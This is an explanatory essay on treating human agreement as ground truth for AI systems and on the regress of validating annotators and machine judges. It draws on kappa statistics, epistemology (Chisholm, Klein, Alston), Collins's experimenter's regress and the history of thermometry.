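# Human Consensus as Ground Truth for AI Systems, and the Regress of Validating Evaluators

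## What ground truth means and how the regress arises

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or grade a system. A spam filter learns from emails that somebody has sorted into "spam" and "not spam", and its developers measure its accuracy by counting how often it sorts new emails the same way a person did. The answer recorded for one item is a label, and a person who assigns labels is an annotator. Annotators make mistakes, have biases and disagree with each other, so developers test them, usually against answers that someone else wrote down in advance, and that person may also be wrong.

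An evaluator is any person, model or procedure that judges whether an answer is correct or good. Each evaluator needs another to validate it, and that one needs validating in turn, which creates the regress of evaluators. How serious the regress is depends on whether agreement among people can count as truth, and on whether anything else could serve the same purpose.

### From field measurement to human labels

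The phrase "ground truth" is much older than machine learning. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces it through the Oxford English Dictionary to a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense came from remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites, and probably from military reconnaissance. At this stage, ground truth meant that somebody had gone to the place and recorded what was there. Woodhouse found the term in CIA papers from early 1964. It was still unfamiliar enough that one paper explained it in a footnote, as "determining the actual state of terrestrial surface environment" in support of airborne sensors. Another paper from the same weeks lists as ground truth hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs, airport logs and an analysis of the exposed materials in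 each target area.

Williams (1972), in *Thermography*, a short note from the US Geological Survey (USGS), called the term "ground truth" simplistic and misleading because it implied that an interpreter of aerial photographs could learn the truth just by looking at the feature on the ground. He preferred "field observation".

In a crop survey for NASA, "ground truth" still had its literal meaning. *Transition Year Labeling Error Characterization Study* (Clinton, 1980) describes how analysts labelled points on satellite images of farmland in six US states by crop. Department of Agriculture field staff had separately recorded what was growing there, and only their record was called ground truth. Tested against it, the analysts' labels had an omission error rate of 24% (grain labelled as something else) and a commission error rate of 4% (something else labelled as grain). The comparison also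 needed checking, because the match between a point on the satellite image and a field on a large-scale photograph could be wrong, so at least two and sometimes five evaluators verified each match.

Later the reference moved from the soil to the data. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, describes "ground" in machine learning as a metaphor, since validation there no longer refers to the earth's surface, and cites a 1977 publication that already used an original image as the ground truth. In a more recent mapping project, USGS had more than a dozen interpreters tag 25,000 pixels one by one to estimate how well a computer had sorted satellite data into types of land cover. The interpreters' readings of images served as the standard, whereas Clinton's survey had tested a person's reading of an image.

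Machine learning inherited this looser usage. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) lists direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus, and synthetic data or simulation as the usual sources of ground truth, and argues that people construct it in every case. Only direct measurement resembles what the reconnaissance writers of 1964 meant by the term. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply a match with the real-world value.

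Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution for foragers, but no record survives of which ones they were. If some of those mushrooms are harmless, a model that correctly classes them as edible is scored as wrong.

### One item from instructions to answer key

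Suppose a developer wants a system that checks news summaries against the articles they summarise. One item pairs the claim "The firm cut 400 jobs in March" with an article reporting that the firm announced in March that it would cut 400 jobs. Annotators must choose "supported" if the article states or directly implies the claim, and "not supported" otherwise.

Three annotators see the item. Two treat the sentences as equivalent and choose "supported". The third notices that announcing a cut is different from making one and chooses "not supported". The developer takes a majority vote and keeps "supported" as the consensus label, the single label produced by combining several people's answers. The developer then adds it to the answer key, the full set of labels used to score answers. If the key stores only winning labels, it doesn't record the two-to-one split.

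The label is then used to train a model or to score one. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to output "supported" for items like this one. In scoring, an output of "not supported" counts as an error, even though the third annotator had the better reading of the article.

Real projects vary the procedure. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017), a study based on two years inside an image-processing laboratory, recounts how Liu and colleagues built a dataset in 2007 for finding the object in a photograph that first attracts attention. No reference answers existed, and earlier researchers had warned that observers may disagree about what stands out. Liu's team collected 130,099 images and picked out by hand 20,840 that, in its judgement, contained only one such object. Three workers drew a rectangle around the object in each image. The team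 kept an image if the three rectangles shared more than 80% of their pixels, which left about 13,000. It then drew 5,000 of these at random, had nine other workers draw rectangles again, and used the average of the nine as the answer. The team used 3,000 images from the two collections for training and the remaining 4,000 of the 5,000 for testing.

Here, averaging replaced the vote, and agreement also determined which images had an answer. Nearly 8,000 images were dropped because three people looked at different things. The test scores therefore measure performance only on images about which people already agree.

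In one of Jaton's examples, an algorithm finds 30 of the targets that people have labelled, misses 18, and flags 12 things that nobody labelled. Its recall, the share of labelled targets it finds, is 30/48, or about 0.62. Its precision, the share of its detections that match a label, is 30/42, or about 0.71. Both scores count matches with human labels, so precision falls if the algorithm finds a target that workers overlooked.

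### What agreement statistics measure

Developers who want to show that their labels are good usually report how often annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is common, because two people who both answer "supported" nearly all the time will coincide often whatever the items contain. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate that chance alone would produce, $p_e$:

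$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take two annotators, A and B, who each label the same 100 claims:

| | B: supported | B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 70 | 10 |
| **A: not supported** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 claims, so $p_o$ = 0.80. Each of them chose "supported" 80 times. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to both choose "supported" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and both choose "not supported" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so $p_e$ = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

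This calculation doesn't use the correct answers. If A and B had each given the opposite label on every item, the 70 and the 10 on the diagonal would change places, but $p_o$ and $p_e$ would stay the same, and kappa would still be 0.375. Kappa therefore can't distinguish a careful pair of annotators from a pair who get everything backwards.

If each claim has one right answer, then A or B is wrong on each of the 20 disputed claims, so at least 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. A and B could also both be wrong on any of the 80 claims they agree on. If both treat announcements as completed events, for example, they will give the same wrong label to every claim of that kind. This is a shared error, a mistake that several evaluators make on the same item, so that their agreement hides it.

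Measurement theory in the social sciences calls the two properties reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects reliability with random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and validity with systematic error, which shifts them all away from what the researcher meant to measure. Kappa bears on reliability, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct.

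### The regress, step by step

Annotators are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a machine judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. In the news summary example, a model writes a summary and a machine judge marks the claim about 400 jobs as supported. Developers then need a reason to trust the judge.

Researchers usually defend a machine judge by showing that its verdicts match those of annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues find that early studies of machine judges relied mainly on this kind of evidence. It rests on the assumption that a measure is valid if it correlates with an already validated measure of the same thing, and they doubt that anyone had properly validated the human judgements. They also show that annotators and machine judges can be given different tasks. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, annotators compared five summaries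 at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies gave their machine judges different definitions of "fluency", or none, and had them score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When the tasks differ this much, a correlation between the human and machine scores is weak evidence that either set is valid.

Brodsky reports in *Who watches the AI watchers?* that a machine judge from Meta agreed with human judgements 88.7% of the time on one test set. We can't tell from this figure whether the machine or the humans were mistaken in the other 11.3% of cases. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher whom Brodsky interviewed, calls this problem "validating validators" and considers it wide open.

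So the developer has to show that the annotators are good. Developers commonly do this with a quality-control set, which is a group of items with supposedly known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Annotators who miss too many of them lose the job, or their labels count for less. But the set's answers can be wrong, and then an annotator who labels an item correctly fails it. If the set contains an announcement like the one about the 400 jobs, and the set's author labeled it "supported", an annotator who reads it carefully will be marked wrong.

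The quality-control set is only as good as the experts who wrote it. A developer can justify trusting the experts by citing their qualifications, which other people awarded, or their past record, which someone had to score. The developer can also ask several experts and report their kappa, a measure of agreement, but this relies on human agreement again, now among the experts.

An expert's error can pass through every later stage of evaluation undetected. The expert marks announcements as "supported." Annotators who object fail the quality-control set and leave. Those who remain agree with each other more, so kappa rises. Developers then select the machine judge that best matches these annotators, and the model that best meets that judge's standard gets the highest grade. All of these measures improve even though the claim about the 400 jobs is still false.

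Two premises turn this chain into a philosophical problem as well as a practical nuisance:

1. No evaluator deserves trust until a trustworthy evaluator has checked it.
2. No check may rest on itself, either directly or by way of a circle.

Suppose some evaluator deserves trust. By the first premise, another trustworthy evaluator has checked it, another has checked that one, and so on. By the second premise, the chain never repeats an evaluator. It therefore needs infinitely many evaluators, but there are only finitely many. So if both premises hold, no evaluator deserves trust.

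The rule against circular validation matters as much as the rule against evaluators validating themselves. If a developer picks annotators because they agree with a machine judge, and then validates the judge by its agreement with those annotators, neither check is independent. Few people accept the conclusion that nothing deserves trust. Avoiding it means weakening a premise, and the classical answers in philosophy and measurement differ over which one.

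### Three claims about agreement

Much of the dispute about consensus labels comes from running together three claims.

- **Agreement makes a label true.** There is no further fact for the annotators to get wrong.
- **Agreement is evidence that a label is true.** The fact is independent of the annotators, and their agreement raises the probability that they have found it.
- **Agreement is a convenient stand-in for truth.** Developers need some fixed answer in order to train and compare systems, and the consensus label is affordable and good enough for the purpose.

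A single project can end up relying on all three claims in turn. Its managers choose majority vote because it is cheap, which assumes only that voting is convenient. They publish a high kappa to show that the labels are accurate, which treats agreement as evidence. Then they call the labels ground truth and count every departure from them as the model's error, as though the vote had decided what was correct.

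The vote on the 400 jobs means something different under each interpretation. If agreement makes the label true, the third annotator was wrong because the other two disagreed, and the regress stops with the annotators. If agreement is evidence, two votes against one favour "supported", but only to the extent that the voters are competent and were not both misled in the same way. Somebody has to establish that, so the regress continues. If agreement is a stand-in, the developer can use the label while admitting that it may be false. Problems arise when a reader treats a score against such labels as a measure of accuracy about the world.

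Woodhouse notes that when nobody can know the true value of a quantity exactly, an ISO standard on measurement accuracy allows an "accepted reference value" in its place. He regards "ground truth" in remote sensing as a colloquial name for this value. The standard also lets people establish the reference value with another measurement method, whose accuracy can then be questioned in turn.

Some hold that agreement makes a label true, at least for some kinds of question. Statistical defences of voting and averaging instead treat agreement as evidence, whose strength depends on how far judges share their mistakes. Proposals to check judges by consistency alone rely on a weaker claim, that contradictions expose errors whether or not agreement proves anything. Others accept consensus as a stand-in for the truth but want the answer key to stay open to revision. Advocates of tests, proofs and observed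 outcomes would use that stand-in only where there is no verifiable check, meaning a test of an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The view that many questions have no single correct label challenges the claims that agreement makes a label true, is evidence for it, or stands in for the truth, because all three assume there is one label to agree on.

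## Answers to the regress in philosophy and in measurement

Greek scepticism contains an early version of the argument that no evaluator deserves trust. Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher who wrote around AD 200, observed in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that people disagree about what is true and so need a criterion, a way of telling true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion. To show that a proposed criterion works, they must show that the beliefs it picks out are true, which they can't do without already knowing which beliefs are true.

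### The problem of the criterion

The modern version of the puzzle comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) reduces it to two questions: (A) what do we know, and (B) how are we to decide whether we know it? He compares beliefs to a pile of apples. We can easily sort good apples from bad because we already know how a bad one looks, feels and tastes. We have no agreed method for sorting beliefs, and because methods can also be good or bad, we would need another method to choose among them.

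A developer who writes labelling instructions can end up in the same circle. The instructions are good if they lead annotators to the right labels on a sample of claims. To check this, the developer has to know the right labels, but may have no way of deciding them except by following the instructions.

Chisholm describes three responses. The sceptic holds that neither question can be answered before the other, so neither can be answered at all. The "methodist" starts with an answer to B. John Locke, for example, decided that credible beliefs derive from sense experience and judged particular beliefs by that rule. Chisholm objects that such a broad rule is arbitrary if nothing supports it. He adds that David Hume, who applied the rule strictly, rejected good beliefs along with bad ones and was left with little more than his own present sensations.

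Chisholm himself is a "particularist", who starts with an answer to A. He holds that we know some things, such as that this is a hand, without applying any test, and that a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken. A particularist works out general rules from cases like these. One such rule is Augustine's advice to trust the senses unless something about the occasion gives grounds for suspicion. The particularist then adjusts the rules until they admit the clear cases of knowledge and exclude the clear cases of error.

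A particularist developer would begin with claims that nobody could seriously contest. If the article reports that the firm dismissed 400 workers in March, it supports the claim that the firm cut 400 jobs in March. Any instruction that yields "not supported" for that claim is a bad one.

The obvious objection to particularism is that it assumes what it ought to prove. Chisholm concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question," but he thinks the sceptic and the methodist beg it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports Robert Amico's complaint that Chisholm gives no independent reason to prefer his assumption to theirs. Chisholm replied that only particularism allows progress towards an account of knowledge, and that the problem has no solution.

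This reply is more useful to a developer than to a philosopher arguing with a sceptic, because a developer already grants that people know many things. The practical difficulty is that people are also confident about cases that aren't clear. An expert who treats announcements as completed events will find it obvious that the firm cut 400 jobs, and will fit the rules to that case along with the others.

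### Where a chain of reasons can end

Sextus also observed that when someone keeps asking for reasons for a belief, the chain of reasons must stop somewhere, return to a reason already given, or continue without end. He thought that none of these gave us grounds for belief. Later philosophers have defended each of the three, and each defense weakens a different part of the argument about evaluators.

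Foundationalists hold that the chain stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. In Aristotle's classic argument, nobody can work through an infinite series of proofs, and a circular proof would require a statement to be better known than itself. So if we know anything by reasoning, that reasoning must start from something we know in another way, perhaps by perception. A foundationalist about evaluators would reject the premise that nobody deserves trust until someone else has checked them.

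Peter Klein, an American philosopher who rejects foundationalism, objects to the point where foundationalists stop giving reasons. *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (Klein 2006) includes a dialogue in which Fred, a foundationalist, traces his reasons back to a basic belief and says it needs none. Sally, a sceptic, asks why he may stop there when he gave reasons at every earlier step. Fred can answer that the belief has some special property, such as being a report of his own sensations. Sally can then ask whether beliefs with that property are likely to be true. If Fred says yes, he has given another reason and the chain continues. If he says no, or doesn't know, stopping looks arbitrary. Klein's later chapter *Infinitism* repeats the paper's example of a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who accepts whatever anyone comes to believe on a Wednesday. Nobody holds that view,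 because nobody has a reason to think that beliefs formed on a Wednesday are better than beliefs formed on a Friday.

Alston (1986) answers this kind of demand in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose that seeing a tree can't justify you in believing a tree is there unless you are also justified in thinking that sight is reliable. Then those two conditions together should need a further justification of the same kind, and so on without end. At some point a condition must be enough simply because it holds. Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?" Klein accepts that a proposition can be justified for someone who has never shown that it is, but he denies that a person can responsibly go on believing it after the question has been raised and understood. An annotator may be excellent though nobody has tested her, but a developer who publishes scores based on her labels will be asked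 for evidence, and her excellence alone doesn't supply it.

Coherentists deny that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next. In the version Laurence BonJour defended in 1985, justification belongs primarily to a whole set of beliefs, because its members support each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* compares this to witnesses in court, whose agreeing testimonies can secure a verdict even though none would be sufficient alone. A coherentist would relax the rule against circular checks among evaluators. Annotators, experts and a machine judge could each gain credibility from how well all their judgments fit together.

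The standard objection to coherentism is that coherence relates beliefs only to other beliefs, so a coherent set might have no contact with the world, like the plot of a novel. BonJour replied that an acceptable system must give weight to beliefs that arise involuntarily, as perceptions do, so that observations can regularly challenge it. He later abandoned coherentism for a form of foundationalism, but his condition is still useful. Excluding annotators who disagree with the answer key increases agreement among the remaining evaluators, but only by removing observations that could have challenged the system.

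Klein's own view, infinitism, is that the chain of reasons has no end and doesn't need one. The usual objection is that finite minds can't run through infinitely many reasons. Klein replies that a proposition is justified only if an endless, non-repeating series of reasons is available for it, but a person needs only to have given enough of those reasons to be justified in believing it. How many are enough depends on the context and on which doubts someone has raised. Peijnenburg and Atkinson note that he rejects the "Completion Requirement", under which nobody has a justified belief until they have finished the whole series.

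A harder objection is that each reason in the series is good only if the next one is, so it is unclear how any of them becomes good. Klein answers that giving a reason creates some justification, even before anyone has supported that reason. Many philosophers find this implausible, since an unsupported reason seems unable to justify anything. Klein also leaves "enough" largely undefined. Even so, infinitism describes fairly well how a careful laboratory works. It checks its evaluators as far as present doubts require and expects to check further when somebody raises a new one.

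### When a regress is vicious

An endless series isn't always a problem. If it is true that a firm cut 400 jobs, then it is true that this is true, and so on forever. The series is harmless because the fact about the jobs settles every later step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes two ways a regress can count against a theory. The regress may reveal some other defect in the theory, or the endless series may itself be objectionable.

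A regress of evaluators is vicious if each evaluator's reliability comes entirely from the evaluator that checked it, because then nothing in the chain makes any of them reliable. The possibility of further checks does no harm if each evaluator has some reliability of its own and a check only gives us better evidence of it.

A little probability theory makes the difference precise. Suppose that an evaluator is good with probability α if the evaluator that validated it is good, and with probability β if that one is bad. Write $p_0$ for the probability that the evaluator at the far end of the chain is good, and $p_n$ for the probability after *n* validations. Then

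$$p_{n+1} = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,p_n$$

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, each validation multiplies the first evaluator's influence by 0.6, so the probability that the latest evaluator is good approaches β / (1 − α + β) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 wherever the chain starts. After ten validations, it is about 0.752 if the first evaluator was perfect and about 0.745 if it was worthless. If β = 0, so that a badly validated evaluator is never good, the probability is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and falls towards zero.

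Atkinson and Peijnenburg develop this result in their book *Fading Foundations* (2017). It removes one worry about endless chains, since a chain with no first member can still give a definite, and fairly high, probability. By the same arithmetic, an expert panel ten validations away adds almost nothing to confidence in today's machine judge, so developers should be less impressed by a distant gold standard. The calculation also relies on α and β, which measure how well each validation separates good evaluators from bad. Somebody has to estimate those numbers, so evidence is needed about each link in the chain rather than about its far end.

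### Judging a source by its own record

The most natural way to estimate an evaluator's reliability would be to check its past results. Alston examines this kind of argument for sense perception. Someone comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and you look out of the window yourself to check. You do the same for a large sample of beliefs, find that 97% were correct, and conclude that perception is reliable.

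Alston calls this argument epistemically circular. Its conclusion isn't one of its premises, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument, but you used perception to establish every premise, and you would have had no right to the premises if perception were unreliable. Cameras don't remove the circularity, because someone has to look at the photographs. The fact that perception lets us predict and control events doesn't remove it either, because we find out whether a prediction came true by looking. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on the source itself, and he thinks memory and reasoning are plausibly basic too.

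Alston still thinks such arguments have some value. If perception can justify a belief without prior proof that perception is reliable, then the 97 correct beliefs in every hundred are justified, and they can in turn justify the conclusion. Someone who already relies on perception in practice and wonders whether this is reasonable can properly use the argument to reach an explicit belief that it is.

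The argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts all perception, because they will doubt its premises too. It also fails to separate good sources from bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later admission that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence, that if crystal balls are reliable, using them to check their own record will show it.

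The encyclopedia also describes a case by Jonathan Vogel in which the defect is easier to see. Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge indicates and has never looked in the tank. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Even if the gauge is accurate, it seems wrong that she could learn this by comparing its readings with themselves.

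Roxanne was bound to score the gauge at 100%, however bad it was. The goldfinch record is different because a second look, by another person or from another angle, can contradict the first. A record of agreement therefore carries some information, even though every entry depends on eyesight. A developer who checks a machine judge's past verdicts against those same verdicts is in Roxanne's position. The judge can fail a test that asks it again with the article's paragraphs in a different order, but that test can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

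Stewart Cohen formulated the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. According to the encyclopedia, this principle rules out all such arguments only if it is strengthened to require that the knowledge of reliability come first, and the strengthened version leads back to the problem of the criterion. Most philosophers would rather tolerate some circularity than conclude that nobody knows anything. They then have to explain why Roxanne's version is unacceptable, and according to the encyclopedia, no explanation is completely satisfactory.

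### The experimenter's regress

Experimental scientists can meet the regress when they look for something nobody has detected before. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Scientists can usually tell that an apparatus works because it gives the right result. For example, physicists Collins had studied knew that they had succeeded in building a type of powerful laser when its beam could vaporise concrete. But when scientists look for something new, they don't know what the right result is. They need a good detector to find out, but they can't tell which detectors are good until they know whether there is anything to detect.

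His main case was gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung aluminium bars in vacuum chambers and fitted them with sensors for minute vibrations. In 1969 he reported that bars far apart had vibrated at the same moments, which he took as a sign of passing waves. The waves he claimed were much stronger than theorists thought possible. Other groups built bars and found nothing. The two sides could disagree over whether the other groups' detectors were inferior or Weber's signals were noise.

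Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they disagreed about which experiments were competent. By 1975 almost all of them had rejected Weber's claim. In Collins's view no experiment had forced them to, because Weber had a technical answer to nearly every criticism. The scientists ended the regress by agreeing, through argument and persuasion, on which experiments to count as good.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists can test a detector without knowing whether the thing they are looking for exists, by calibrating it with a substitute signal. Weber's critics fed electrical pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their equipment recovered them. Weber's method of analysis was much worse at finding the pulses. He answered that real waves might have a different form, which his method would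 detect and theirs would miss. The critics then ran their own data through his method too and still found no waves.

Franklin also stressed two of Weber's mistakes. An error in one of Weber's computer programs had produced false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's even though the two sets of records used clocks four hours apart, so he was matching vibrations from different times.

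Collins answered that calibration works only if the substitute signal is similar enough to the unknown one. An electrical pulse might affect a bar differently from a gravitational wave, and how similar the two were was part of the dispute. Collins thought Weber weakened his own position by accepting the pulses as a fair test. Collins also objected that Franklin had relied on published papers and had read them knowing how the controversy ended, whereas scientists at the time still had to decide which of many criticisms were serious.

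Collins is right that no rule compelled them, and that calibrating with a substitute signal always assumes that the signal resembles the real one. But the clock error fits his account less easily, because nobody had to know whether gravitational waves exist to see that a method that finds simultaneous events four hours apart will find them anywhere. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, and the waves were much too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

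Before that detection, the physicists had used artificial signals to test themselves. In 2010 a few members of the collaboration secretly inserted one into the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning it was a drill.

Quality-control items serve as substitute signals in labelling, and they rest on the same assumption. The people who write them tend to choose items with clear answers, because they need to be sure the answers are right. Ordinary work also includes items whose answers aren't clear, like the announced job cuts. Passing the test shows that an annotator can handle the clear items, but someone must still argue that the rest are similar enough. Labelling also has a counterpart to the misaligned clocks. A developer can pair claims with articles on unrelated subjects, without needing an expert to write the answers. An evaluator that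 still marks many of these claims "supported" is faulty.

### How the thermometer got its scale

The history of temperature measurement is the best evidence that people can build a trustworthy standard without already having one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

At first people could judge temperature only by touch. Early instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, were glass tubes without numbered scales, in which air or liquid expanded when warmed. People trusted them because the liquid usually rose in things that felt hotter. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope gives one reading. People came to trust the thermoscope over touch in such cases, although they had first trusted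 it because it agreed with touch. They still accepted most judgments made by touch.

A scale with numbers needed fixed points, things that are always equally hot. Early candidates included body heat, melting butter and the air in deep cellars. Without a thermometer, nobody could measure whether a candidate was constant, but they could see whether a thermoscope returned to the same mark each time. The temperature of boiling water varied with the air pressure, the vessel and how vigorously the water boiled. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc removed the air from water and then heated it well above the normal boiling point before it boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which was much steadier.

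Makers then marked the freezing and boiling points as 0 and 100 and divided the distance between them into equal parts. This assumes the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, but different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one marked the same way read about 44.

Chang uses this disagreement to state the problem of the criterion for measurement. We can't observe temperature *T* directly, so we infer it from the length *L* of a column of liquid by a rule *T* = *f*(*L*). To test the rule, we would need to compare *L* with known values of *T*, but the rule is our only way to get them.

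De Luc tried to find the true temperature independently. He mixed equal amounts of water at different temperatures, on the theory that the mixture should be exactly halfway between them, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to that value. But the theory holds only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, as critics pointed out, and testing that assumption requires a thermometer.

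In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using a much weaker assumption, that a body has only one temperature at a time. So if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree when placed together. Regnault built mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass, which all matched at 0 and 100 degrees, and compared them at other temperatures. At high temperatures they disagreed by several degrees, because the kinds of glass expanded differently. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed much better. He therefore preferred air thermometers, but did not claim to have proved that they gave the true temperature.

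He was wise not to claim it. If someone relabelled every air thermometer, replacing each reading *t* with *t*²/100, the fixed points would stay at 0 and 100 and the instruments would still agree perfectly, but 50 would become 25. Agreement among instruments can rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it can't show which of two consistent scales is correct, and kappa has the same limit.

Physicists needed theory to go further. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the work that an ideal heat engine could do, so that the definition didn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small changes in temperature that resulted. From these changes they could estimate how far a gas thermometer departs from Thomson's scale. They made the measurements with ordinary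 thermometers of the kind they wanted to correct.

This circle was harmless because the corrections were small. Suppose the thermometer needs correcting by a tenth of a degree and the correction it gives is off by 1 percent. The corrected reading is then wrong by a thousandth of a degree, and the improved instrument can be used for another round. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the original. He counts the process as progress if the new standard is more precise, more consistent or usable over a wider range. Nobody has to know the final answer in advance. The process begins from an unproved starting point, as foundationalists recommend, but that starting point can be corrected later.

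### What a labelling task may lack

Developers could hope to improve labels in the same way, by using annotators' judgments to revise the instructions, using the revised instructions to correct annotators' mistakes, and revising the answer key as needed. This may not work, because the method depends on several features of temperature that labels often lack.

Regnault could assume that each body had a single temperature, but people may disagree about whether a claim-article pair has a single correct label. He also responded to disagreement by rejecting instruments, whereas the team building the dataset of eye-catching objects kept the workers' method and dropped any image on which three workers disagreed. Dropping those images makes the answers consistent, but it also removes the evidence that could show the method to be faulty. Researchers who test machine judges for consistency have a similar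 choice between fixing the judge and discarding the items it judges inconsistently.

His thermometers were also physically separate, so the mercury in one tube didn't respond to the reading on another. Annotators learn from the same instructions, often share a language and background, and may lose work if they depart from the expected answers. Their agreement could come from any of these influences.

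Temperature appears in laws about pressure, melting, chemical reactions and engines, and a badly distorted scale would make those laws complicated or useless. Some labels can also be checked against other evidence. A radiologist's label of "tumour" can be compared with a biopsy, and a claim that a firm cut 400 jobs can be compared with the firm's later payroll. But the payroll doesn't show whether a March article supported the claim, which depends on what the article states or implies. A label for the most eye-catching object in a photograph may have little to be compared with except where people look.

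Finally, the temperature standards were already nearly right when correction began, so each round left a smaller error than the last. In a quality-control set, a misreading can instead spread to more annotators with each round of selection. Old thermometer readings could also be converted to a new scale if the observer had recorded the instrument. Later developers cannot do the same with a stored label of "supported" if neither the two-to-one vote nor the instructions in force at the time were recorded.

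## The view that agreement makes a judgement true

The view that agreement makes a judgement true is strongest for questions about what words mean. "Nice" meant foolish centuries ago, but it now means pleasant because that is how English speakers use it. There seems to be no further fact about its meaning that they could all get wrong. A purist who insisted that it still means foolish, and that every other speaker is mistaken, would have misunderstood what a meaning is. Defenders of the view have tried to extend it to moral questions and even to questions of fact.

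Asking whether it makes sense to say that the whole group is wrong helps to show how far this view extends. If it makes no sense, agreement settles the question. Otherwise, something besides the group's present agreement must make the judgement true or false.

### Words and agreement in judgements

Even with words, the test requires care. English speakers together settle that "gold" names a certain metal, but they could all mistake a particular lump of pyrite for gold. The size of the group also matters, because three annotators may share an odd idea of what "imply" means that other speakers can correct.

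Both points apply to the claim that the firm cut 400 jobs in March. If English speakers generally came to say that a firm had "cut" jobs as soon as it announced the cuts, "supported" would become the right label. Two annotators out of three can't change usage in this way, and their votes are at most evidence of how other people speak. A change in usage also wouldn't affect how many people the firm employed.

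In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 241), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being asked whether human agreement decides what is true and false. He answers that truth and falsity belong to what people say, and that people agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in a form of life, not agreement in opinions. By a form of life he means, roughly, the shared activities and reactions that give words their use.

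In section 242 he adds that people who communicate must agree in judgements as well as in definitions. A definition of "red" is no help to people who sort tomatoes and grass differently every time. He compares this to measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but we wouldn't call something measuring unless its results were fairly constant. If careful people with good tape measures kept getting different lengths for the same table, "length" would lose its use. Because they mostly get the same length, the word has a use, and the claim that the table is two metres long is either true or false. If everyone misread the tape on one occasion, everyone would be wrong.

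Wittgenstein therefore concedes that a label means something only if people agree about many ordinary cases. If annotators couldn't agree that a report of 400 dismissals supports the claim that the firm cut 400 jobs, they would have no shared idea of support, and their labels would be meaningless. He doesn't concede that agreement makes any particular label true. Annotators who share an idea of support can still all misapply it to a harder item.

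It is less clear that a whole group could be wrong about all the plain cases at once. Later in the book, Wittgenstein asks what it would be like for everybody to believe that twice two is five. He suggests that these people might have a different calculus, or be doing something we wouldn't call calculating. In that case it is hard to say what they have got wrong.

### Peirce and the end of inquiry

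There is a serious argument for extending the view to matters of fact, although doing so looks unpromising. Nobody can compare a belief directly with the facts. A doctor who wants to check a claim about ulcers examines a tissue sample, describes it and defends the description to colleagues. If people can aim at truth, then truth must, it seems, have some connection with what such checking would establish.

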